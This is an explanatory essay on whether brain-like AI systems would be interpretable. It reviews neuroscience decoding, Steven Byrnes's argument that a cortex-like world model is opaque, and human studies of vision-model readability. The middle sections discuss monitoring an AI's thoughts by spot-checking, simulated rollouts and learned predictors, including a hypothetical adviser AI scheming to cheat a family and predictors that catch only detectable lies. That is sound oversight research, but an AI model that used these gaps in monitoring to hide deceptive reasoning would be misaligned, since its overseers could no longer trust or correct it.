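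The scans support modularity at a coarse scale, since most of the voxels that responded to people were in one area. Within the brain's language regions, however, features that predicted one voxel predicted voxels in other regions about as well as voxels in the same region. Tang's team likewise found that most of the word sequences they decoded from the whole brain could also be decoded from a single region. So an observer who knows the region can often tell what kind of thing is going on, but seldom which concept is involved. For example, electrodes might show that a homeowner is afraid, but not whether she fears the debt or the move.

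### A chip as a test subject

Researchers have few ways to check an interpretation of a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip from early home computers, while it ran three video games. They could record every transistor at every moment.

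One method was to disable a single transistor at a time, as neuroscientists learn from brain injuries. Some transistors were essential for starting *Donkey Kong* but not the other games. They perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, that this game happened to need, so they are not specific to *Donkey Kong*. Other transistors switched in step with the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, though their function is not to represent brightness. The analyses found real patterns but missed the chip's organization, which engineers already understand.

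A chip differs from a brain in many ways, and neuroscientists have more careful methods than the ones in this test. Jonas and Kording also compared only three games as "behaviors," and with 30 they would probably have seen that the supposed *Donkey Kong* transistors mattered in other games too. The evidence for the Halle Berry neuron is better, because it responded to new pictures and to her name. But the patient saw only about 100 pictures, so the neuron may also respond to things that weren't shown.

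### Full access to the system

Artificial networks are far easier to test than brains. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded about 47 units per session from a brain with roughly 86 billion neurons, while researchers probing AlphaZero could use every activation in a layer. Researchers can also copy an artificial network, change one connection in the copy, and run both versions on the same input. Surgeons can stimulate a patient's neurons, but they can't return the brain to its earlier state if something goes wrong.

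Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their chip, and simple methods still misled them. Access makes it easy to test an explanation, but somebody has to come up with the explanation first.

Researchers who found a neuron for debt in the household adviser, for example, could test it on a million invented families to see whether it also responded to something else. They would still need to include families that had only debt or only the other feature, which is difficult when nobody has thought of that feature.

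## Steven Byrnes's case that a cortex-like world model is opaque

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, thinks engineers would struggle to read a brain-like AI even with full access to it. He thinks it quite possible that people will build human-level AI on the brain's main principles, and has written a long series of posts about making such a system safe. In January 2026, he announced a substantial revision of the series in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

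### Short rules, enormous contents

Byrnes's argument starts in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), where he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He means that its outputs start out no better than chance and become useful only through learning during the person's life. A deep network that starts with random weights also learns from scratch, and a blank flash drive does so trivially.

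The parts that learn from scratch are mainly the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth and supply innate reactions and drives, such as hunger. Byrnes originally estimated that 96% of the brain learns from scratch, but he lowered the figure in 2024 after deciding that he had included too much.

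Genes specify how the cortex's connections change with experience, how it uses what it has learned, how its regions connect and how fast each one learns, so Byrnes doesn't think it starts as a blank slate. He thinks these rules are probably fairly simple, because the same rules have to work for vision, language and quantum mechanics. They can rely only on very general regularities, such as the fact that things are often made of other things.

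The rules produce a complex world model. An adult's includes the fact that tires are usually black, the exceptions to that fact, and a sense of which inequality to try on a certain kind of math problem. Martin Luther King's also included whatever he knew about composing a speech. None of this knowledge is labeled, because nobody entered it by hand.

Deep learning has the same division, since engineers understand the code that trains and runs a network but not the resulting weights. Byrnes expects that someone could read the code of a brain-like AI and know exactly how its artificial cortex learns, yet be unable to read the store of knowledge that the code builds.

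This problem also applies to genes. A gene that made people want as many descendants as possible would spread, but it would have to act on the neurons that represent "descendants". Those neurons get their meaning only through learning, and some people never form the concept, so the genome can't specify which neurons they are.

### Where neuroscientists disagree

Byrnes isn't sure how many neuroscientists share his view, because few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He counts Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins as likely allies. His opponents include evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who believe the cortex contains innate modules for particular tasks. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk by a researcher who had been working on a related theory since 2016, praises Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns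 and a part that steers it.

Byrnes draws some of his evidence from newborns, whose behavior seems to depend mostly on the brainstem, and some from the cerebellum, where about 50 billion tiny neurons mix incoming signals. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it can hardly specify each of these neurons' connections, and Byrnes thinks the fine wiring is random. If so, the neurons that receive the mixed signals have to learn what those signals mean.

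A commenter with detailed knowledge of neuroscience raised several objections. When researchers kept animals' eyelids shut to prevent visual experience, neurons in the visual cortex still responded to edges at particular angles. The cortex also contains orderly maps of the senses, which are similar in species that separated as much as 64 million years ago. The commenter doubted that animals would have evolved without such an innate head start. Byrnes's partial answer is that learning can begin before birth, since waves of spontaneous activity in the retina might give the visual cortex input to learn from.

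This dispute matters less for readability than for neuroscience. Even if the cortex has innate features such as edge detectors, most of what an adult knows, including what a mortgage is, would still be learned and unlabeled. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, some social concepts may have a predictable place in the cortex, which would give researchers somewhere to start looking. The commenter eventually agreed that a program that learns from scratch could end up working much as the brain does, and that the cortex's innate features are probably not essential.

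### Ten million nodes

Byrnes gave his most concrete example in a discussion of his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He imagined a world model resembling a Bayes net, a network whose nodes stand for facts or events and whose links represent how they affect one another's probability. It has 10 million nodes and a billion links, each of the form "NODE 1984357 implies NODE 9238572 with strength 0.16209". That link might mean that a certain brand of tire often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nothing in the network indicates this. A plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers. Byrnes asked his opponent for a procedure to determine whether a given plan would kill 200 million people.

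Byrnes estimates that a person consults their world model about five times a second. An AI thinking at human speed would therefore consult its own about 18,000 times an hour. If a person spent one minute checking each consultation, an hour of the AI's thinking would take 300 hours to check. One minute is probably too little for a list of several thousand nodes, and Byrnes expects brain-like AI to run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

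Labeling the model once looks more feasible. At a minute per node, 10 million nodes would take about 167,000 hours, which a staff of 1,000 could finish in roughly a month. Labeling the links as well would take 100 times as long. The staff might also be unable to label some entries because, as Byrnes points out, a charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of learned habits that are hard to describe. Still, labeling a frozen model of this size looks possible, though it would be a very large project.

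Overseers also wouldn't have to check every thought. One person who checked a random thought every minute would see 1 in 300. If a harmful scheme took 1,000 thoughts, the checker would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one, but only a 28% chance if it took 100. These figures assume that the checker would recognize a harmful thought seen in isolation, which is doubtful. If the household adviser were planning to cheat the couple, one of its thoughts might be only about the date they sign a form.

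The model would also keep changing. Byrnes considers continual learning, in which a system keeps learning for as long as it runs, essential to brain-like AI. A person without it would be like someone who cannot form new memories. He estimates that people edit their world models about as often as they consult them. A node that researchers had labeled "fixed-rate mortgage" might gradually come to cover any loan with steady repayments, making the label wrong.

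How quickly the labels would go out of date depends on how much each edit changes. If every edit changed a different link, five edits a second would change about 158 million links in a year of nonstop running, or 16% of the total. Most of the map would then last for months. But the edits would probably cluster around whatever the system was working on, so the map would be least reliable for the system's newest ideas, which overseers would most want to check.

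Researchers could pause the system whenever they needed to update the map. Byrnes replies that a less careful company running 100,000 copies at full speed would overtake them. This is a problem of competition rather than readability, and a law that applied to both groups could reduce it.

Byrnes also compares reading an AI's thoughts to trying to judge how well Magnus Carlsen is playing a chess game from a database dump of the connections in his brain during the game. Other grandmasters share most of Carlsen's chess concepts, yet the dump would be useless to them. The comparison illustrates well the difference between sharing concepts and locating them, but it makes the task sound harder than it would be with an AI. Researchers could probe the AI's activations for known concepts, as others did with AlphaZero, instead of only examining its connections.

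### A small difference, not equality

Byrnes considers both brain-like AI and deep networks opaque, though not necessarily equally so. He set out much of this view in a discussion with Mayer in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*. Mayer hoped to understand intelligence well enough to write a world-modeling program in ordinary, readable code. Byrnes accepted that if Mayer's approach led to an inscrutable world model and language models led to an even more inscrutable one, this would be a reason to favor Mayer's approach, but "a very minor reason". If one system does a task with a trillion unlabeled parameters and another does it with "only" a billion, he considers both inscrutable.

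In the January 2026 revision, Byrnes wrote that a brain-like AI's world model may or may not be easier to understand than a language model's, and he called the question a "red herring". Either way, he argued, people would have to deal with a huge number of entries that are hard to describe and keep changing, and with competitors who don't stop to inspect their own models. In the discussion about the 10 million nodes, his opponent insisted that a brain-like model should be easier to understand. Byrnes replied that a 100-kilometer asteroid is also easier to survive than a 150-kilometer one, but that either would kill everyone.

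He also told Mayer that language models arguably have some safety advantages, because they rely on human knowledge and concepts and write out some of their reasoning in words, though it is unclear how much of their processing those words reveal. The kind of system Mayer wanted to build might have neither advantage. So Byrnes allows that the more structured system might be slightly easier to interpret but still harder to oversee.

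The asteroid comparison holds only if both systems are far beyond what anyone could read. That may be true today, but interpretability tools are improving, and a thousandfold difference in size could determine which becomes readable first. Whether the difference is minor therefore depends on how good the tools will be when people need them, which Byrnes's argument doesn't establish.

### Taking the labels off

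Some researchers hope to avoid opaque networks by building AI from logic or probability, whose models look much easier to read. Wentworth argued against this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a standard diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. With one letter for each variable, the model is

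P(A, B, C, D, E) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A) · P(D | B, C) · P(E | D)

where A is the season, B is rain, C is the sprinkler, D is wetness and E is slipperiness. But the same formula could describe someone's sleep. The season affects the temperature of the bedroom and how much the person exercises, both of these affect how well they sleep, and sleep affects how much they get done the next day. The mathematics is identical, so everything that made the model look readable was in the labels.

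Wentworth regards connecting the parts of a model to things in the world as the central task of interpretability. To know whether a node labeled "tree" tracks trees, someone has to ignore the label and investigate, as they would with a neuron. He suggests it may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because neurons have no names to mislead people.

Byrnes agreed with the main point but found the title too strong. If deep learning needs 5,000 unlabeled parameters for a task and a probabilistic model needs 5, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to understand, but if the numbers are a quadrillion and a trillion, people can't understand either. He thinks today's probabilistic models mislead people because they have a handful of parameters that humans chose, whereas a model of the whole world would have billions of nodes that a program learned from data.

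Mayer offered a counterexample from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. In Python this takes one short line, (a + b) % 12. A neural network may instead learn a method based on Fourier transforms, which represents numbers by the sines and cosines of angles. At 30 degrees per hour, 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Together they make 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Mayer pointed out that this method would be harder to understand than the usual one even if somebody rewrote it in clean Python, so the difficulty depends on the procedure as well as the labels.

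Byrnes answered that the example isn't typical, because the one-line program has no unlabeled parameters, and no program like that could cope with the real world. As a fairer comparison, he proposed two image classifiers, one a neural network with 100 million weights and the other 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. He considers the Python version only slightly less inscrutable. Mayer replied that people can prove things about code more easily and can use automatic tools to simplify it. Byrnes thought the simplified program would still be inscrutable, though less so, because the visual world is too complex for any simple program to capture.

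Wentworth's argument seems right about locating concepts, but people also want to follow how a model reaches its answers. A person can trace a decision tree from the first question to the final answer without knowing what any of the questions refer to. One commenter observed that researchers would celebrate finding that a neural network was doing standard probabilistic inference on a giant Bayes net, even if they couldn't read the net itself. People who build a Bayes net already know what kind of inference it does. A structured system might therefore be easier to follow step by step, though people would still need to know what the nodes stand for to judge whether the steps made sense.

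### Testing plans in simulation

Byrnes's opponent in the discussion about the 10 million nodes had a plan for avoiding much of this reading. He wanted to keep a brain-like world model separate from the policy, which is the part of the system that chooses actions. He expected this world model to be more compact than today's largest language models and closer to human thinking, and therefore easier to map. Once researchers had mapped it, they could test any policy as follows:

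1. Put the policy in control of an imagined situation.
2. Let the world model predict what happens after each action, and repeat this for many steps.
3. Look at the outcome, and discard the policy if too many simulated futures end badly.

Engineers call each of these imagined futures a rollout. For example, the household adviser could advise 10,000 simulated families, and researchers could count how many lost their homes for no good reason.

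This proposal deserves more credit than Byrnes gave it. Researchers wouldn't have to understand the policy, and they would need labels only for the outcomes they cared about, such as a family losing its home, rather than for all 10 million nodes. It also partly meets his demand for a procedure, since plans would be judged by their predicted consequences instead of by a list of node numbers.

Still, it depends on a correct label for "loses its home" and a world model that predicts well in situations nobody has encountered before. Rare disasters can also go unnoticed, because 10,000 simulated families with no bad outcomes would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 3 in 10,000. A policy that could distinguish simulated families from real ones might also behave well only in the simulation.

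Byrnes's own main objection is that the policy would keep changing. He thinks competence at anything difficult requires reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats what has worked and avoids what hasn't. A mathematician whose proof strategy fails is less likely to try it on the next similar problem, and Byrnes thinks people become good at mathematics, business or law by repeating this process countless times. An AI that founded companies would have to learn the same way while it worked, so the policy that passed the test would soon be out of date.

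His opponent had more modest systems in mind. His main example was a self-driving car with a model that could predict traffic reliably for 30 seconds, and he admitted he couldn't name a use much beyond driving. Rollouts look promising for a car because the time is short and a collision is easy to define, but less so for an AI that runs a business for years, where the worst outcomes may be hard to specify in advance.

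### Overseeing thoughts without reading them

Another commenter objected to the comparison with Carlsen because, in Byrnes's own theory, the brainstem helps steer Carlsen's thinking without understanding chess. It relies on what Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, small predictors that learn to translate the cortex's activity into terms the brainstem can use. For example, one predicts from a person's current thoughts whether they should start salivating, then adjusts based on what happens next. The commenter suggested that people could oversee an AI in the same way, by training predictors for things they understand. Byrnes accepted the point and revised his text in March 2026.

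He had already suggested something similar. Engineers could install 30,000 Thought Assessors, one for every word in the dictionary, each estimating whether the AI's current thought related to its word. They would work much like the probes trained on AlphaZero. To train them, people could label videos second by second while the AI watched. This would largely remove the 300 hours of checking, because the assessors would run automatically, and nobody would need to grade every thought for honesty if an assessor could do it.

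It is then hard to make sure that the predictors are right. They may miss new ideas for which the dictionary has no word, and they may become less accurate as the world model changes. Dishonesty is particularly hard to detect, because a predictor trained on videos of people deceiving each other may not recognize when the AI itself is being deceptive. Overseers could label the AI's own statements instead, but they could label only the lies they caught, so the predictor might learn to detect only the kind of lies that get caught. Byrnes worries that the predictors would give overseers a limited, unclear and distorted view of the world model.

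Overseers might also use other AIs as checkers. Byrnes doubts that an AI could read the thoughts of an equally capable one in real time, and suspects that even running 1,000 times faster wouldn't be enough. People would also need some other way to make the first trustworthy checker.

### Matching against a readable model

Byrnes would like to prove that an AI is trying to do what people want, which would require knowing what the relevant parts of its world model mean. He thinks this most likely can't be done, but he describes two approaches that might help.

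The first would start with a large world model that people can read. His example is Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s in which people wrote common-sense knowledge by hand as logical statements. It contains hundreds of thousands of concepts with human labels. Researchers would try to match its structure to that of the AI's world model and copy the labels across.

Wentworth's example shows why this might fail. The sidewalk and sleep diagrams have exactly the same structure, so nobody could tell them apart by structure alone. But a larger network is much less likely to share its whole structure with another by accident. Debt, for example, has links to lenders, interest, repayments and shame, each of which has links of its own, and few other concepts would have the same pattern.

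Byrnes is somewhat encouraged that computers can learn to translate between two languages without translated examples. Later work that translated between the internal spaces of text models without matched examples adds to this evidence. But those models had learned from similar text, whereas people wrote Cyc by hand and a brain-like AI would learn largely from its own experience. Byrnes expects a fuzzy match at best, with some concepts corresponding to several on the other side and others to none. He sees only "the faintest glimmer of hope" of proving anything about an AI's motives this way. He would still like someone to build a good, freely available model of this kind, since researchers have no really good one to experiment on.

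The second approach is the natural abstraction program, which has produced a theorem about when two agents must share a concept. Byrnes first understood it as an attempt to define everything in terms of objects in three-dimensional space, and he doubted this could work for honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell or even daytime. Wentworth corrected him and used daytime to illustrate how the program handles such concepts. Like the temperature of a gas, daytime can be measured in many places, such as outside someone's house or office.

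Byrnes remained mildly skeptical. He expected a powerful AI to invent concepts that people lack and to consider plans that would change the world so much that existing concepts might no longer clearly apply. Wentworth expected that people could learn the new concepts, just as someone who grew up in a desert could learn about snow. That is a reasonable reply to the worry about new concepts, but it doesn't help much with old concepts in a changed world. For example, a definition of "person" that works today might not determine whether a computer copy of someone's mind counts as one.

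Byrnes supports interpretability research as one part of a safety plan, but he objects to relying on it. Much of his own research is on how the brainstem and hypothalamus give people social instincts, and he hopes engineers could give an AI similar ones. People generally come to care about their friends even though genes can't specify where in the cortex the concept of a friend will form, so giving an AI such instincts might require engineers to read less of its world model.

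## Vision models that judge similarity as people do

Nobody has built a brain-like AI, so Byrnes has to argue from what one would probably be like. Researchers can test part of the question directly in vision models. They can measure how closely a model's similarity judgments match people's and, separately, how well people understand the model's features. If sharing human concepts makes a system readable, models that do well on one measure should tend to do well on the other.

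Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems judge the same things to be similar. Measuring it is a way to test whether they share concepts.

### Picking the odd one out

Psychologists often study similarity by showing people three pictures and asking which one doesn't belong. By picking one, a person implicitly judges the other two to be the most alike. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects.

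A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, x. Researchers can measure how similar it considers pictures i and j by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

S_ij = x_i · x_j

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, turn these similarities into choices. For pictures a, b and c, the probability that the model picks c as the odd one out is

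P(c) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

The more similar a and b are compared with the other pairs, the more likely the model is to pick c.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background color. Suppose a simple model represents each picture with only two numbers, one for how much it looks like a furry mammal and one for how sandy the background is. The fox is (1, 1), the cat is (1, 0) and the starfish is (0, 2).

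| Most similar pair | Similarity | exp(similarity) | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | 1 | 2.7 | Starfish | 24% |
| Fox and starfish | 2 | 7.4 | Cat | 67% |
| Cat and starfish | 0 | 1.0 | Fox | 9% |

If we double the mammal number for every picture, the similarities become 4, 2 and 0, and the model picks the starfish 87% of the time. The model has the same information as before but now groups the animals as people do.

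A model's score is the share of triplets on which it makes the same choice as people. Random guessing would score 33%. On THINGS, even an excellent model is unlikely to score much above 67%, because people often disagree with one another.

### Where models and people part ways

Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected a dataset, Levels, from 473 people. Some of its triplets show three quite different things, some show three things of the same kind, and some show two things of one kind and one of another. The researchers tested a range of models, then retrained them to match people's similarity judgments and tested them again.

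| Triplet | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different kinds | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three of the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models were good at telling one kind of thing from another but poor at judging how different kinds are related. For example, one model represented lizards as close to certain plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colors or backgrounds. After retraining, it placed lizards near other animals. When the items in a triplet were all of different kinds, the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did.

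Retraining directly on THINGS wouldn't have worked well, because a powerful model would overfit to such a small set of images and forget much of what it knew. The researchers therefore went through a teacher:

1. They took a strong vision model and learned a formula, x′ = Wx + b, that adjusts its numbers to fit people's choices on THINGS, much as doubling the mammal number did for the fox and the cat. This raised the model's score from 44% to 62%.
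2. They used this teacher to judge ten million triplets of photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled images.
3. They trained other models to reproduce the teacher's choice probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

The retrained models also did better at other tasks. When learning new categories from one labeled example per category, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model became 2.7 times as accurate at recognizing pet breeds. They also did better when test images came from different subtypes than the training images, and their accuracy on photographs that vision models usually misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. They tended to be less certain about triplets that people took longer to judge.

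The 2024 preprint of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* cites earlier findings that a model's training data and objective strongly affect how well it matches human similarity judgments, while its architecture makes no significant difference. Models trained on Ecoset, an image collection meant to better reflect the natural environment, also had severe difficulty matching those judgments. These results suggest that training on human judgments is a more reliable way to get human groupings than imitating the circumstances in which people learn. However, they come from ordinary deep networks, and a truly brain-like design might do better.

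The abstract expresses the hope that this work will lead to more interpretable AI. But the paper's tests measured agreement with people and performance on tasks, not whether people could understand the retrained models' features better.

### Scale did not make models easier to read

An earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), measured readability but not alignment of this kind. It compared nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on 400 million images, using about 84 units from each. A unit is a neuron or a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image.

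Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more. When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between models. None of the newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which Olah had examined. Models were no more readable when they were more accurate, or when their decisions, including their mistakes, were more like people's. This is evidence against the part of Olah's curve where readability rises as models approach human performance.

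The 80% accuracy also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's activation. When Zimmermann and colleagues picked slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply. Participants could recognize what activated a unit most strongly but poorly understood its ordinary behavior.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, argue that the method was also unfair. A participant who sees that corn barely activates a unit can reject a picture of corn without knowing what the unit does respond to. To test this, the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 53% of the time for the model ViT-B/32 and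 60% for ResNet-50.

In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve on its baseline, 40 points compared with 47 for ViT-B/32. Each model gained about 57% of the points available to it, so the correction removes ResNet-50's lead but does not clearly put ViT-B/32 ahead.

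### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues then ran their own test on six models. Two had learned from labeled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that they can be adapted to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model's final representation, because individual neurons can respond to several unrelated things. They kept between 545 and 1,305 features per model, focusing on those that mattered for recognizing objects. For each feature, participants saw an artificial image designed to activate it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and maps of where in those photographs it was active. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected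 the feature to be active, which the researchers call localizability. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in it. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

The pointing score has to allow for the fact that some features are active over a much larger area than others. Let p be the share of the image where the feature is less active than at the clicked point, and let m be the corresponding share for the feature's average activity. The score is

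s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

For example, suppose 70% of an image has below-average activity. A click on a point more active than 85% of the image scores 0.75, and a click on a point more active than only 35% scores 0.25. A click on a point of exactly average activity always scores 0.5, which counts as chance.

The researchers scored each description by using CLIP to measure how closely it matched close-ups of the places where the feature was most active. Mismatched texts and images score about 0.19. CLIP was also one of the tested models, so they repeated the scoring with six other models. Among the five tested models of the same size, ViT-B scored highest and SigLIP lowest every time.

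| Model | Learned from | Pointing (chance 50) | Describing (chance 0.19) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labeled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labeled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 80.0 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

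The four foundation models were less readable than the two older ones, though DINOv3 and CLIP did almost as well as the smaller ViT-S on the pointing task. Models that did well on one task mostly did well on the other.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in pointing and second to last in describing. An engineer who ranked the models by how understandable their features seemed would probably have put DINOv2 first. Confidence was also a poor guide in the study of how people chose homes.

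### Which properties went with readability

Colin and colleagues checked whether the more readable models had anything else in common. The p-value in the table is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two measures were unrelated.

| Property of the model | Correlation with pointing score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Features active in small areas | 0.91 | 0.011 |
| Agreement with people on broad similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.036 |
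| Agreement on broad similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.110 |
| Agreement on fine similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.705 |
| Agreement on fine similarity (NIGHTS, another dataset) | −0.41 | 0.418 |
| Reliance on the same parts of an image as people | 0.14 | 0.798 |
| Recognizing which parts belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy at classifying images | −0.48 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy at dividing a scene into labeled regions | −0.54 | 0.27 |

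The strongest correlation was with locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is confined to a small part of the image. The researchers measured it with

H = (√n − |x|₁/|x|₂) / (√n − 1)

where x lists the activity at each of n points, |x|₁ is the sum of the entries and |x|₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In an image with four points, a feature active at only one point scores 1, a feature equally active at two points scores 0.59, and a feature equally active everywhere scores 0. It makes sense that local features are easier to understand. If a feature is active only on a turtle's shell, people can see what to look for, but if it is active across the whole pond, they have to guess what matters. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why it scored nine points higher than DINOv2 in the pointing task, though their descriptions scored almost the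 same.

Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found no reliable relationship between how concentrated an individual unit's activity was and how well people understood the unit. They compared units rather than whole models and used a different measure, so the two results may be compatible. Still, the link between locality and human understanding is less well established than a correlation of 0.91 suggests.

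The result for broad similarity is the most direct evidence that models that share human concepts are also more readable. People who try to name a feature look for what the example images have in common. In Lampinen and Greff's article, a model placed a buffalo, a spider and grass close together before retraining. If a feature responded to all three, few people would guess why. A model that keeps animals apart from plants is more likely to have features that match categories people already know.

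Agreement about fine similarity, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, would help less with this, because it has little effect on whether someone can describe a feature as "butterfly wings". Colin and colleagues add, citing Gröger and colleagues, that models already tend to agree with people about fine detail, which would leave little difference between models for a correlation to detect. This doesn't fit Levels well, because agreement on its fine-grained triplets ranged from 46% to 63% across Muttenthaler's models.

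It didn't help either when models relied on the same parts of an image as people. A model and a person may both use a dog's face, but the model may be responding to something about the fur that the person wouldn't think to mention.

### How much six models can show

With only six models, the correlation of 0.84 is very uncertain: by a standard approximation, the true value could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.98. The table also contains nine correlations, and even if none of the properties were related to readability, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The description task gave a similar correlation with THINGS, 0.85, but it used the same six models, so it isn't independent confirmation.

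The same uncertainty applies to the paper's claim that capability and readability are unrelated. Describing scores correlated with accuracy at labeling regions at −0.77 (p = 0.07), nearly as strong as the result for THINGS but in the opposite direction. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed superhuman features that people can't easily understand, which resembles the downturn at the end of Olah's curve. Their data neither support this strongly nor rule it out.

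A more serious problem is that Muttenthaler's figures imply the opposite correlation. The preprint gives THINGS scores for four models of the same names before retraining: 35% for ViT-B, 39% for ViT-S, 43% for SigLIP and 51% for DINOv2. Their order in the pointing task was exactly the reverse. ViT-B also did worst and DINOv2 best on the broad triplets in Levels. The models may not be identical, since Muttenthaler's team trained its own ViTs and Colin's team took theirs from a public library, and the two teams may have measured similarity differently. But if the sign of the correlation depends on such choices, we can't learn much from it about human-like concepts in general.

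Readability scores can also depend on the tool that extracts the features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to explain features of a ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, then to predict from each explanation where the feature would be active. The ViT's features scored lowest on all three image collections with the type of autoencoder that Colin's team used, but came first or second on all three with another type. Several other common interpretability measures mostly did not agree with this score or with one another. These results don't refute Colin's ranking, because human participants are a better test than a language model reading captions. Colin's team also trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, and the two older models stayed ahead when the analysis included only features that both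 autoencoders had found.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from further correlations. Muttenthaler's team has published its retrained models, so someone could test people on Colin's pointing and describing tasks, using the same model before and after retraining. If readability rose with alignment, differences in size or original training data couldn't explain it. Retraining might also make features more local, so the researchers would have to measure that too.

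Participants in these studies judged one feature at a time, so even a clear success would show that people can locate and label an AI's concepts, but not that they can follow its computations. The results also may not carry over from vision to other kinds of concept. Debt doesn't occupy a definite part of a household's finances the way a turtle's shell occupies part of a photograph, so it isn't obvious what a local feature would be in the household adviser.

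### Models that resemble the brain

None of the six models has a brain-like design. A closer test would choose models by how well they predict recordings from the brain's visual areas, then measure how readable the models are. No published study appears to have done this.

The indirect evidence gives little reason to expect a strong effect. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found that vision models that classify images more accurately also tend to match brain recordings better, with a correlation of 0.53. But neither Zimmermann's team nor Colin's found that more accurate models were more readable. If a model's match to brain recordings mostly reflects its accuracy, a closer match may not make it more readable either.

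Choosing the models would also be difficult. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) points out that models get similar scores for matching the brain even when they differ in many ways, so these scores may not distinguish models that work like a brain from models that merely predict its activity. The paper proposes comparing how a model aligns with several brain regions instead of ranking it on one. Researchers might need such a comparison to tell whether the more brain-like of two models is easier to read.

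## Brain-inspired networks said to have readable parts

Some developers already claim that a brain-inspired design makes a model readable. Pathway, an AI company in Palo Alto, says on its website that the interpretability of attention in its language model, Dragon Hatchling (BDH), "emerges from the architecture itself". Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier words to interpret the current one. The website shows only what the company claims, but its researchers have also published a long paper with the design and some experiments.

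### Memory on the connections

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes BDH as a graph whose nodes are neurons. Training sets some of the connections, which stay fixed while the model is in use. The other connections, called synapses, are the model's short-term memory, and they start at zero and change as the model processes text.

They change by a Hebbian rule. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection gets stronger when one neuron helps to make another fire. In BDH, if neuron i fires with strength yᵢ and neuron j fires just afterwards with strength xⱼ, the synapse between them changes roughly as follows:

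σᵢⱼ ← u(σᵢⱼ + yᵢxⱼ)

The number u is slightly below 1, so old memories fade. For example, if yᵢ is 0.8 and xⱼ is 0.5, the synapse grows by about 0.4.

The model passes each piece of text through several layers, and each layer has four steps:

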